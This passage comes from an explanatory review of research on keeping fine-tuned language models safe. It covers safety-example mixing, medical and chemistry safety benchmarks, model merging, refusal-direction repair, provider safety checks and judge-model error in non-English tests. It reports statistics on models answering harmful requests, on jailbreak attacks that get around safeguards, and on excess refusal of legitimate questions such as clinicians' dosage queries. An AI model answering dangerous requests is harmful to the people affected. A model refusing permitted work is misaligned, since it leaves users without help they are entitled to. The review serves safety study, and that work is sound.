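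The problem also occurs with data that wasn't written to cause it. In Dolly, a public instruction dataset, researchers found 391 examples of choosing between options for good reasons, such as which vehicles to avoid if you don't want a flat tire. Models trained on these gave more misaligned answers about which job applicants to avoid than models trained on 391 random Dolly examples.

But a customer would have to know which setting needs the extra examples. Bakman and colleagues knew because they had built the test questions to mirror the training data. They acknowledge that finding the affected settings in advance may be hard, and they leave methods that don't require this knowledge to future work. Putting good answers from the affected setting into the prompt nearly eliminated the problem in most cases without further training, but this also requires knowing which setting is affected. A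 general instruction to consider the context reduced misaligned privacy answers by up to 6 percentage points and sometimes made the other results worse.

### Similar to which data?

In experiments so far, safety examples have tended to work better when they resemble the customer's data or a setting close to it. Other studies recommend examples that are less similar to that data, or similar to something else, but they compare different datasets.

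In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Llama-2-7B on safety data, as a developer would before release, and varied how closely that data resembled a customer's later fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the harmful-answer rate was 44.7% for the copy with the most similar safety data and 39.7% for the copy with the least similar. Adding generic safety examples as 3% of the fine-tuning data lowered these rates to 27.7% and 17.3%.

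Hsiung and colleagues suggest that refusals are easier to overwrite when the model learned them from a narrow range of prompts close to the later data. These results come from copies whose original safety training used 5,000 examples. With 1,000, a random selection did worse than the most or the least similar examples, so the pattern is less clear. The findings concern earlier training, which a customer can't change except by choosing another model, so they aren't a reason to avoid matched examples during the customer's fine-tuning.

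Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, instead compared the safety examples in the customer's job with the developer's original ones. They analyzed the mixed loss, in which λ is the weight of the safety term. Their safety gap measures how much worse the fine-tuned model predicts the original safe answers than an ideal model would. They proved that

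safety gap = O(1/λ) + O(TV(D̂, D_s)) + O(E[TV(μ̂, μ_s)]) + O(E[KL(μ_s ‖ μ̂)])

Here D_s and μ_s are the distributions of the original safety prompts and their answers, and D̂ and μ̂ are those of the added examples. TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the self-distillation method. E is an average over the original prompts, and O(·) means "at most a constant times". The limit on the safety gap therefore tightens as λ grows and as the added examples become more similar to the originals.

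The proof assumes that the log-probabilities stay within a fixed bound, that the model can reproduce every set of answers exactly, and that training finds the best possible solution. Real fine-tuning only approximates these conditions. The result is an upper limit, so examples unlike the original ones could still work well. The accompanying experiment used general instructions in place of safety data, so it doesn't test refusals.

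A second theorem limits the loss of task performance:

task gap ≤ λ · Σ D̂(x) · KL(μ̂(x) ‖ μ_f(x)), summed over prompts x in both datasets

where μ_f(x) is the distribution of the customer's own answers to x. Only prompts that are in both datasets count, and only if their answers differ. Rewriting a safety example in the customer's format doesn't create an identical prompt, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a cost from it. In Eiras and colleagues' experiments, the cost was indeed usually small.

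Developers rarely publish their original safety data, so Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, had each model create a substitute by writing harmful requests and answering them. They then filtered the requests and replaced unsafe answers. They tested the substitute on five ordinary tasks, with safety examples making up 10% of the training mix. The table shows average harmful-answer rates for the substitute and two public collections, Aegis and BeaverTails.

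| Model | No safety examples | Aegis | BeaverTails | Written by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.95% | 2.53% | 14.01% | 0.50% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.28% | 3.62% | 31.60% | 0.58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.41% | 11.78% | 42.21% | 10.70% |
| Mistral-7B | 45.54% | 12.81% | 43.42% | 13.68% |

OLMo 2 is the only one of the four models with public training data. Its original safety examples gave a rate of 0.60%, about the same as the model's own substitute. The substitute also resembled the original examples more closely than the public collections did. This fits the theorem, but similarity leaves much unexplained. On a scale from 0 to 1, Aegis and BeaverTails were about equally similar to the original data (0.32 and 0.31 for requests alone, 0.22 and 0.27 for requests and answers together), yet BeaverTails did far more damage.

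### Which safety examples help most

Zhang and colleagues also got poor results with BeaverTails. When they added random BeaverTails examples at a ratio of one to 100, the average harmful-answer rate rose from 20.2% to 59.2% in Llama-3-8B and from 19.1% to 50.1% in Qwen2.5-7B. Both research groups blame low-quality examples. Customers who add a public collection without reading the answers can therefore end up with a less safe model than if they had added nothing.

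Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, examined what makes an example useful. They sorted the same 2,483 generic examples into four types, according to whether the request was harmful and whether the answer refused it. Refusals of harmful requests reduced harmful answers most. They also rewrote the answers to about 3,000 harmful BeaverTails requests as refusals, and the rewritten examples worked better than a random selection of BeaverTails examples labeled safe. The problem with BeaverTails therefore seems to be its answers more than its requests.

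They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions, adding either random examples or refusals spread evenly over the categories of harm, and compared the results. Without safety examples, the model gave unsafe answers to an estimated 58% of requests designed to get around its safeguards.

| Safety examples added | Random selection | Refusals spread over categories |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
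| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

The number of examples mattered much more than how Pham and colleagues chose them. Careful selection helped most with about 100 to 150 examples, which may be as many as a customer can write or check.

*DataRx* selects examples according to what a particular model gets wrong. The researchers averaged the model's hidden states for 100 refusals and for 100 harmful answers. An answer's refusal score R is its cosine similarity to the first average minus its similarity to the second, averaged over all layers. Each safety example then gets the value

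value = R(safe answer in the example) − R(model's own answer)

In one case, the safe answer scored 0.14 and the model's own answer scored −0.10, so the value was the difference, 0.24. If the model already refuses a request firmly, the value is near zero or negative, and the model learns little from the example.

Choosing the highest-value examples from BeaverTails gave Llama-3-8B a harmful-answer rate of 13.7%, compared with 59.2% for random ones. Mistral-7B's rate fell only from 88.3% to 62.4%. The method made less difference with Aegis, a better collection, where Llama-3-8B's rate was 4.3%, compared with 7.5% for random examples and 6.0% for Pham and colleagues' selection. A later table in the same paper gives Llama-3-8B's rates with the new method as 17.2% for BeaverTails and 5.5% for Aegis, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.

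*GR-SAP* also supports using requests that the model answers unsafely. Typically, less than 10% of the answers that models wrote for themselves were unsafe. When Fang and colleagues removed the unsafe answers and their requests for Llama-3-8B, its harmful-answer rate after fine-tuning was 5.0%, not much better than with no safety examples. When they kept the requests and replaced the answers with safe ones, the rate was 0.6%. Most of the method's benefit for this model therefore came from correcting its unsafe answers.

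### When safety examples cause excess refusal

Pham and colleagues also found that more safety examples made the model refuse harmless requests more often. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), when the safe answers only stated a refusal, Llama-3.1-8B declined 54% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones after 256 safety examples and 82% after 2,048. When the answers explained why the request was harmful without stating a refusal, it declined 35% after 256 examples and 34% after 2,048. With 2,048 examples of either kind, the model answered at most 2% of harmful requests.

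The share of general data also matters. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian Portuguese model whose developers greatly increased the number of refusal examples but kept the amount of general data the same. General data fell from about 49% of the training mix to 10.6%, and excess refusal nearly doubled.

Beyond a certain point, adding more safety data may not reduce harmful answers. When Fang and colleagues raised the share of safety examples from 10% to 30% while fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on mathematics, its harmful-answer rate on one difficult test set rose from 0.9% to 8.1%. They suspect the extra data made it harder for the model to distinguish safe requests from unsafe ones. Zhang and colleagues saw similar increases in some runs with Aegis.

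In Eiras and colleagues' tests, safety examples matched to the customer's format usually led to more refusals of harmless requests than generic examples did. The original Llama-2-7B-Chat refused even more of them, 78%. One remedy is to add harmless examples that look harmful. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that adding one such example for every safety example lowered an 8-billion-weight model's refusals of harmless requests with suspicious wording from 74–84% to 30–51%. It also raised the rate of harmful answers, from 2.1% to 5.1% when the safety examples were the hardest ones and from 3.1% to 7.9% when they were random.

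## Medicine, chemistry and other specialist fields

A clinic or a chemistry supplier receives legitimate questions about poisons and overdoses every day, so it can't use a model that often refuses them. But harmful requests in its field may look nothing like the general ones in public safety datasets. Many medical models have proved less safe than comparable general models, although the difference varies enormously between models and tests. Almost no studies have measured what happens when a customer adds safety examples to a specialist fine-tuning job.

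### Why general refusals can miss specialist harm

Public safety examples mostly use everyday words for dangerous things, but a chemist may use a systematic name, a formula or a trade name. *ChemSafetyBench* (Han, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tested general chat models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 with more than 30,000 prompts about some 1,700 chemicals, most of them hazardous or controlled. The models gave a larger share of unsafe answers when requests about making a substance used less familiar scientific names. The researchers also found that tokenizers split chemical names into fragments averaging four to six characters, much as they split words in Amharic or Telugu. They suggest this partly explains why the models knew so little chemistry.

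A second difficulty is that a harmful query can look like a professional one. An intensive-care nurse and a poisoner might both ask how much of a sedative stops a patient's breathing. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) built MedHarm, a set of 1,100 harmful medical queries in ten categories, including poisoning, overdose and drug-facilitated assault. About 40% of the queries have a professional or forensic framing. They also collected 1,000 harmless questions from US medical licensing exams and ran both sets through commercial and open filters. Llama-Guard-3-1B, an open filter from Meta, blocked 98.6% of the harmful queries but also 64 or 74 of the harmless ones (the paper gives both figures). OpenAI's moderation filter blocked only one or two harmless questions but let through 54% of the harmful queries. *CARES* (2025), which introduces a medical test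 of over 18,000 prompts, reports that many chat models also made both kinds of error, answering subtly reworded harmful requests and refusing safe ones with unusual wording.

A model can also do harm by answering a legitimate question wrongly. Han, Tang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about the health risks of a toxic pesticide and is falsely told that it is safe. On their yes-or-no questions about the properties and permitted uses of chemicals, even GPT-4o did little better than random guessing. The models are old, but refusal examples can't solve this kind of problem, because learning to refuse doesn't teach a model which pesticides are toxic.

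A bare refusal is not always a good answer either. Li and colleagues scored answers for "safe helpfulness", which means leaving out harmful detail while still offering useful guidance, such as advice to see a doctor. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 96.2% without a filter. When Llama-Guard filtered the queries first, most received only a standard refusal, and the score fell to 1.3%. Medical safety examples therefore need to teach the model how to direct people to proper care as well as when to refuse.

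### Medical models and their general counterparts

In *JMedEthicBench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how medical training affects refusals in Japanese by comparing medical models with the models they came from. They based harmful requests on 67 guidelines of the Japan Medical Association and spread each request over a three-turn conversation that starts innocently and becomes more explicit. Two judge models scored every answer from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest).

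| Size | General model (Qwen3) | Medical version (II-Medical) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 5.60 | 4.50 | −1.10 |
| 32 billion weights | 6.40 | 4.85 | −1.55 |

Medical training lowered the score at both sizes, and the larger model's score fell more. The general versions were already weak compared with Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which stayed above 9 in every turn. Across all 22 models in the study, the median score fell from about 9.5 in the first turn to 5.5 in the third, so a customer who tested only single requests would miss much of the problem.

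The medical models were also weak in English, which suggests that Japanese was not the main cause. But both pairs involve the same family of medical models, so they can't separate the effect of medical data from that of one developer's training method.

Li and colleagues' results show how much that method may matter. The next table gives the share of MedHarm queries answered with any unsafe medical content, even if partial or hedged. The judge model agreed with human reviewers on 91% of a sample of 200.

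| Medical model | Started from | Medical model, unsafe answers | General chat version, unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraMedical | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 61.2% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.8% | 1.6% |
| Aloe-Beta 8B | Llama-3.1-8B, without chat or safety training | 23.9% | 1.6% |
| Aloe-Beta 7B | Qwen2.5-7B, without chat or safety training | 22.6% | 20.7% |

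The first two models started from the same chat model and both received medical training, yet one lost most of its refusals and the other hardly any. So medical subject matter alone can't explain the loss of refusals. Li and colleagues suggest that the training objective also contributes, but they did not vary the objective.

They also conclude that medical training makes unsafe answers more specific and easier to act on. The overall figures only partly support this. The share of queries that received concrete harmful guidance rose from 1.5% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 47.5% in UltraMedical, mainly because UltraMedical gave many more unsafe answers. Concrete harmful guidance made up 78% of UltraMedical's unsafe answers, compared with 81% for the general model Mistral-7B-Instruct and 90% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

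A low overall rate of unsafe answers can hide a serious weakness in one category. Grok-4.3 gave unsafe answers to only 8.7% of all queries but to 75.5% of those about chemical and biological weapons, which account for most of its failures. UltraMedical did worst on illegal organ removal and anesthesia, where 92.7% of its answers were unsafe. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also did worst in that category, with 11.8% of its answers unsafe.

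### What Aloe-Beta's improvement measures

Aloe-Beta 8B gives unsafe answers 23.9% of the time, 22 percentage points worse than Meta's chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues present Aloe-Beta as an exception because they compare it with the Llama-3.1-8B base model, which gave unsafe answers 59.7% of the time. Meta had not yet trained that base model to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. Li and colleagues credit the improvement to Aloe-Beta's safety-focused medical data.

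Aloe's developers started from the base model, so comparing Aloe with it is a reasonable way to measure the effect of everything they did. *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues, 2025) describes how they fine-tuned the model on about two million examples, some 80% of them medical. They then merged it with related models and used DPO to teach ethical behavior and resistance to requests designed to get around safeguards. Any of these stages could have lowered the rate, and no version of the model was trained without the safety data. A customer who starts from a finished chat model can't infer from this result that similar data would make that model safer, or even keep it as safe as it was.

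### The conflict over UltraMedical

Nakao and Takemoto (2026) got a different result in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*. Each model controlled a simulated hospital robot and received 270 harmful instructions in nine categories, such as delaying emergency help or exposing patients' records. The model could refuse or reply with a command in JSON, a structured format that software can read. A judge model checked whether the response violated the American Medical Association's principles of ethics.

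Seven of 14 medical models violated the principles less often than the general models they were paired with. The average difference was 3.4 percentage points in favor of the medical models, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.451). UltraMedical was consistently safer than its counterparts, whereas Aloe, OpenBioLLM and Meditron3 were less safe. MedGemma was less safe than its counterpart at 4 billion weights and safer at 27 billion.

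The two findings about UltraMedical conflict less than they seem, because the general models behaved very differently in the two tests. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to only 1.6% of MedHarm queries, so medical training could make it much worse. In the robot test, all 17 models in the Llama family had violation rates above 60%, with an average of 80.7%. Those 17 seem to include the medical versions. If so, UltraMedical was "safer" there but still violated the principles in most cases, and it did poorly in both studies.

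The format of the replies may explain why the general Llama models did so badly. Nakao and Takemoto cite earlier evidence that models refuse less reliably when they have to produce structured output. This is consistent with the weaker refusals that Lyu and colleagues found for requests written like mathematics problems. The format could also have made UltraMedical look safer than it is. A model trained heavily on medical questions might become worse at writing robot commands, and an invalid command might not count as a violation. The main results include refusals of harmless instructions but not the share of invalid commands, so it is unclear whether this happened.

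UltraMedical's training history doesn't resolve the conflict either. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues list it among the medical models that had safety alignment, while Li and colleagues describe its medical training as lacking explicit safety constraints. Being listed as safety-aligned is also a poor guide to whether a model answers safely, since OpenBioLLM is on the same list and OpenBioLLM-8B gave unsafe answers to 61.8% of MedHarm queries.

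Nakao and Takemoto also tried a general remedy that needs no training. They added a reminder to behave responsibly to the prompts of the 17 least safe models, which lowered the average violation rate only from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the reminder, one of these models, the small MedGemma, refused 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%.

### Chemistry and biology

The evidence for chemistry and biology is weaker because researchers have mostly tested specialist models without comparing them with their starting models. *SoSBENCH* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,000 harmful prompts covering biology, chemistry, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. The prompts involve substances and hazards that regulations identify as dangerous, and often use names that only a specialist would recognize. A judge model measured the policy violation rate, the share of prompts that received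 a disallowed answer. The table covers the four specialist models with a clear main field.

| Model | Main field | Violations in that field | Violations in pharmacology | Violations in all six fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemDFM-v1.5-8B | Chemistry | 45.4% | 88.0% | 59.3% |
| PsychoCounsel-Llama3-8B | Psychology | 63.2% | 78.0% | 61.7% |
| Med-LLaMA3-8B | Medicine | 68.6% | 89.4% | 75.2% |
| BioMistral-7B-SLERP | Biology | 90.2% | 98.8% | 91.5% |

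ChemDFM did best in its own field, chemistry, but PsychoCounsel did slightly worse in its own field, psychology, than it did on average. Two broader science models had overall rates of 71.8% and 72.9%.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that specialist models offer no added safety, and suggest that specialist training can make models less likely to refuse harmful requests. Their figures support the first conclusion better than the second. Open general models in the same test had rates of harmful answers from 34.8% for Llama-4-Maverick to 94.8% for a small DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion weights, and all the specialist models fall within that range. It is unclear whether specialist training made those models worse, because there are no results for the models they were trained from. Jiang and colleagues also favored prompts that had drawn harmful answers from three small general models, which may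 have raised the rates. The four models in the table are of similar size.

The results for general models are more informative about general refusals. GPT-4.1 can score as low as zero on AdvBench, a common set of general harmful requests, but it violated policy on 50.3% of these specialist prompts and on 85.0% of those about pharmacology. The AdvBench and specialist figures come from different judges, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. GPT-5 did much better overall, at 20.4%, but it was also weakest in pharmacology, at 41.8%. Pharmacology was the weakest field for every specialist model too, including those built for medicine. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 are both now more than a year old.

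### Adding safety examples to specialist training

None of these comparisons is between versions of the same specialist model trained with and without added safety examples. They show where refusals are weak, but not whether a customer could strengthen them by changing the training mix.

Han, Kumar and colleagues (2024) created harmful medical requests with safe answers for *MedSafetyBench* and fine-tuned public medical models on them. The models became safer on medical requests and kept their medical performance. However, many medical models of the time had little safety to preserve. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues list no safety alignment for MedAlpaca, PMC-LLaMA, Meditron, MMed-LLM-2 or BioMistral. As in the RefusEU experiments, the improvement may therefore be weak evidence about a finished chat model. Han, Kumar and colleagues also trained on the safety examples after the medical fine-tuning,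 whereas a customer would usually mix them into the medical fine-tuning data.

The closest experiment to such a mix used general safety data, with poor results. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, fine-tuned three models with 1 to 2.6 billion weights on public datasets for healthcare, law and finance. In some runs, the training mix included up to 5,000 conversations from HH-RLHF, a public collection in which people chose the better of two answers. These conversations made up 30% of the healthcare mix and about 7% of the other two. Each setup ran three times and was tested on 200 general harmful requests. Any reply without a refusal phrase counted as an answer.

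Without safety data, the damage was modest in the two models that started with working refusals, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Their harmful-answer rate rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The largest increase was in Gemma after healthcare training, from 1.5% to 11.8%. Adding the safety data raised the average rate by another 9.6 points, and Gemma's rate after healthcare training to about 56%. Results also varied widely between runs. In three runs of the same finance job with different random seeds but no other changes, Gemma answered 2.0%, 15.0% and 69.5% of the requests.

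Paramkusham blames the safety data, because most of the preferred answers in HH-RLHF are helpful replies rather than refusals. When Gemma was trained on only these answers, without specialist data, its harmful-answer rate rose from 1.5% to 24.5%. The same type of data slightly lowered the rate in TinyLlama, which had answered all 200 requests before this training. The experiment adds to the evidence from BeaverTails that a dataset's name doesn't show what its answers teach a model, but it provides little evidence about the effect of training on refusals.

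The law and finance comparisons have a further weakness because the runs with safety data also used more than four times as much specialist data. The healthcare comparison is easier to interpret because the runs with and without safety data used the same 9,502 medical examples.

Preference training on 5,000 HH-RLHF pairs after the specialist job changed almost nothing, but it was not a fair test of DPO. The training loss stayed at about 0.693, which is the value when the model prefers the better answer no more strongly than the frozen copy does:

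L_DPO = −log σ(0) = log 2 ≈ 0.693

So the model had learned essentially nothing from the pairs. The study also included no harmful medical, legal or financial requests, so it tested whether general safety data preserve general refusals during specialist fine-tuning, but not whether they protect against harm in the specialist field.

### Merging a specialist model with a safer one

Customers can also try to repair a model after specialist training. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) describes MergeAlign, which adds the changes from safety and chat training to the changes from specialist training:

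θ_merged = θ_base + (θ_field − θ_base) + (θ_chat − θ_base)

Here θ_base stands for the weights of a model without either kind of training, θ_field for those of a specialist model built from it, and θ_chat for those of the developer's chat version. The researchers used Llama-3-8B with one specialist model for medicine and another for finance. They compared merging against two methods of preference training, DPO and ORPO, which they applied to the specialist models through LoRA adapters. The table gives the share of safe answers to general requests from BeaverTails and the average score on tests of specialist knowledge.

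| Model | Medicine, safe answers | Medicine, knowledge | Finance, safe answers | Finance, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist model | 67.8% | 61.4% | 79.7% | 74.5% |
| Specialist model after DPO | 68.5% | 59.5% | 68.5% | 70.4% |
| Specialist model after ORPO | 81.5% | 59.8% | 83.7% | 74.1% |
| Merged model | 99.7% | 61.3% | 99.7% | 74.1% |
| Meta's chat model | 99.3% | 58.1% | 99.3% | 70.8% |

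The merged models were as safe on these requests as Meta's chat model and, on average, kept nearly all their specialist knowledge. Some individual scores fell, however, and one on financial questions asked in conversation dropped from 74.4% to 67.6%. Merging also made a mathematics model less safe and worse at mathematics.

Merging's advantage probably comes partly from the extensive safety training already in Meta's chat model. The DPO and ORPO runs used only 7,000 examples from HH-RLHF, a dataset that worked poorly for Paramkusham. In medicine, ORPO reached 86.1% with a different safety dataset and 89.6% when it trained all the weights on HH-RLHF. When Paramkusham tried a similar merge with a small safety adapter trained on HH-RLHF answers, the rate of harmful answers barely changed, ending 1.3 points higher than without the adapter.

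The MergeAlign experiments measured only general harms. They don't show whether the merged medical model would refuse a dangerous request phrased as a clinical question, or whether it would refuse legitimate questions from doctors. The researchers left specialist safety tests to future work.

### Restoring the original model's refusal direction

The only repair study here that measures general and specialist safety separately appeared in November 2026. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, start from the refusal direction of the original chat model and build it into the fine-tuned model's weights. Their method, SPECTRA, changes the output h of a selected part of the network to

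h′ = h + β · r, with β = α · (r · Πh)

where r is the original model's refusal direction and α sets the strength of the change. Π keeps only the part of h that lies in directions the fine-tuned model uses most when it processes harmful requests. If little of a harmless request's output lies in those directions, β is close to zero and the answer hardly changes. The method needs no further training and no safety examples from the specialist field.

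The researchers applied the repair to public specialist versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B. The general test consists of 100 direct requests from AdvBench, and the medical test uses requests from MedSafetyBench. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the legal and financial requests, which the researchers then filtered by hand. The table shows harmful-answer rates before and after the repair.

| Model | Field | General requests | Requests in the field |
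|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Medicine | 0% → 0% | 28.8% → 11.6% |
| Llama 2 | Law | 0% → 0% | 17.0% → 6.5% |
| Llama 2 | Finance | 0% → 0% | 8.5% → 7.1% |
| Gemma 2 | Medicine | 1% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% |
| Gemma 2 | Finance | 21% → 0% | 71.8% → 7.0% |

Before the repair, four of the five models answered at most 1% of the general requests but between 8.5% and 28.8% of the requests in their own field. A customer who tested only general requests would have judged these four models safe. The main results don't cover how often the original chat models answered the specialist requests, so part of the weakness may have existed before the specialist training.

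The repair reduced harmful answers in every field, although all its information about refusal came from general requests. This is some of the best evidence that general safety training teaches models something useful for specialist fields, even when they fail to apply it there after fine-tuning. But the benefit was uneven. The Llama finance model gave only two fewer harmful answers out of 142. The researchers also chose the strength of the repair separately for each model, so a customer who used one standard setting might get weaker results.

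General refusals improved most under attacks designed to get around safeguards. The success rate of one automated attack fell from 31% to 6% in the Llama medical model and from 66% to 1% in the Gemma finance model, but only from 62% to 47% in the Llama finance model.

The repair had little effect on specialist knowledge. Both medical models kept the same scores on two medical tests, while scores in law and finance moved by up to about three points in either direction. The share of 1,000 ordinary instructions that the models refused rose by only 0.2 percentage points on average, compared with 7.5 points for the safety vector that Abu Shairah and colleagues build into a model's weights. But those instructions came from Alpaca, a general dataset, and few would resemble a toxicologist's question about a lethal dose. The low figure therefore doesn't rule out excess refusals for the customers they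 would harm most.

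## Provider checks and errors in measuring safety

When a customer fine-tunes a model through Microsoft or OpenAI, the provider tests the result and blocks it if it gives too many harmful answers. Neither company states which languages its test covers or lists medicine or chemistry as a separate subject, so a model can pass and still be unsafe for its intended users. When customers and researchers run their own tests, grading errors and chance can shift the harmful-answer rate by as much as changing the safety examples does.

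### Microsoft's checks

Microsoft offers fine-tuning of OpenAI's models and some open ones through its Foundry service, and it checks each fine-tuning job twice. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, software first screens the training data for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate and unfairness. If it finds content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer is told which categories caused the failure. After training, a program simulates a conversation with the new model and checks its replies for the same four kinds of harm. If the rate of harmful output is too high, the customer can't deploy the model. Customers can't change the thresholds, even if they have set their own content filters.

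That description names only models from the GPT-4 period. In May 2026, Microsoft confirmed that it still tests fine-tuned models and keeps only the verdict, "deployable or not deployable". It is less certain that the data screen is unchanged, because the confirmation covers only the test of the finished model. That month, Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* listed the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, o4-mini, a private preview of GPT-5 and four open models, including Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. It is unclear whether the open models go through the same test.

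The data screen could also reject safety examples, since each one contains a harmful or sensitive request and a DPO pair also contains a harmful answer. Microsoft's description mentions no exemption for them. Ayala (2025) reported a similar problem in a Microsoft forum post, *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*. The screen rejected violent text that Ayala's organization needed to train a classifier, even though Microsoft had already allowed the organization to modify the filters on its deployed models.

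Microsoft does not disclose which languages either check covers, but two related documents suggest that it is safest to assume English. The test of the finished model uses Azure's "risk and safety metrics", and Microsoft offers customers risk and safety evaluations in which GPT-4o grades the answers. In April 2026, Microsoft said these evaluations were best used in English. It had compared GPT-4o's grades with those of human raters on 500 English texts for each type of risk, and warned that the results might not hold in other languages.

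Microsoft also says it based the fine-tuning checks partly on its content filtering. In June 2026, it listed eight languages in which it had specifically trained and tested those filters: English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. Quality may vary in other languages, such as Hindi or Swahili. Microsoft does not say in either document that these limits apply to the fine-tuning checks, but they probably do, because the checks and filters share technology.

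Even in English, the comparison with human raters was fairly loose. The judge and the raters scored severity from 0 to 7, and in the most lenient comparison Microsoft counted scores within two levels of each other as matching. By default, Microsoft passes an answer that scores 3 or less, so a judge's score of 2 would match a rater's score of 4 even though the first is a pass and the second a fail. Agreement was high for self-harm and sexual content but lower for violence and hate, partly because the raters and the judge worked from different guidelines.

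The four categories also don't cover some harmful requests in specialist fields. A question about taking an overdose would probably count as self-harm, but a request for help forging a prescription fits none of the four.

### OpenAI's checks

OpenAI tests each model after fine-tuning in 13 categories, according to the June 2026 version of its supervised fine-tuning guide. The categories include hate, threats, self-harm, sexual content, violence, illicit acts and advice that breaks OpenAI's policies. Each has a pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many answers in any category fail. The guide doesn't list the thresholds or the languages used in the tests. Harmful medical or chemical requests might come under "advice" or "illicit", but OpenAI doesn't say how many, if any, the tests include.

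The guide does not describe any screening of training data, but *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI checks fine-tuning data for openly harmful examples.

Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service on ordinary English instructions. Afterwards it answered fewer harmful requests, while two open models trained on the same data answered more. They suspect that OpenAI adds safety measures during or after training. Such measures would be good for customers but would make it impossible to isolate the effect of the data. Partway through the tests, OpenAI flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of ten test questions about promoting political beliefs. The researchers dropped those questions and continued.

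The result of a safety test can also change when the customer has changed nothing. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a dataset had passed the safety test earlier but failed when they repeated the job with the same settings. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from recurring, which suggests that the fault was in the test rather than the model.

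OpenAI is phasing out self-service fine-tuning. It closed the service to new organizations on May 7, 2026, and on July 2 to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Model optimization* listed GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions for supervised fine-tuning and DPO, GPT-4o for training with images, and o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o, along with their fine-tuned versions, on January 14, 2027, eight days after new jobs end. Customers who then move to an open model on their own machines will have no provider to test it for them.

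### Tests built around English

Researchers' tests also favor English. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies from June 2021 to June 2025 and found that developers train and test safeguards mostly on English data that reflect Western norms. To cover other languages, researchers often machine-translate English prompts, which can change the meaning and leave out local risks. About 90% of the datasets included at least one of the best-resourced languages, and under 8% included any of the least-resourced.

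Only seven of the 43 studies in the review tested models both with and without fine-tuning. The researchers stopped after ten pages of search results, so they probably missed some relevant work, but that is unlikely to explain such a large imbalance.

More than half of the studies (23) used language models as judges, and four relied on people alone. Krasnodębska and colleagues warn that judge models can miss subtle harm, and that some prompts written to get around a model's safeguards also mislead the judge. Perspective API, an automatic grader from Google that estimates how toxic a reader would find a text, gives significantly different scores in different languages. Human graders are also imperfect, since people from different cultures may disagree about whether an answer on politics or religion is harmful.

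### When the judge is worse in one language

A judge makes two kinds of error. It can miss harmful answers, and it can mark harmless ones as harmful. The rate it reports is

measured rate = s · p + f · (1 − p)

where p is the true harmful-answer rate, s is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly marks as harmful.

Suppose a model answers 20% of harmful requests in both English and Swahili. The judge catches 90% of the harmful answers in English but only 50% in Swahili, and wrongly marks 2% of the harmless ones in each language. The measured rates are

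English: 0.90 × 20% + 0.02 × 80% = 19.6%

Swahili: 0.50 × 20% + 0.02 × 80% = 11.6%

The model looks much safer in Swahili, although the true rates are the same.

The Aya study is one of the few that directly compare a model's safety ratings with those of native speakers. They found about twice as many harmful answers as GPT-4 did. Safety training reduced harmful answers by 46% according to the native speakers and by 53% according to GPT-4. GPT-4 therefore greatly underestimated the rate of harmful answers but was much closer on the relative improvement. These figures combine several languages, so they don't show whether GPT-4 was less accurate in Hindi than in French.

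Agreement in English doesn't settle the matter. The judge that Fraser and colleagues used, a fine-tuned Mistral model, had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 with human graders in tests by its developers. Kappa adjusts the share of matching grades for matches that would occur by chance:

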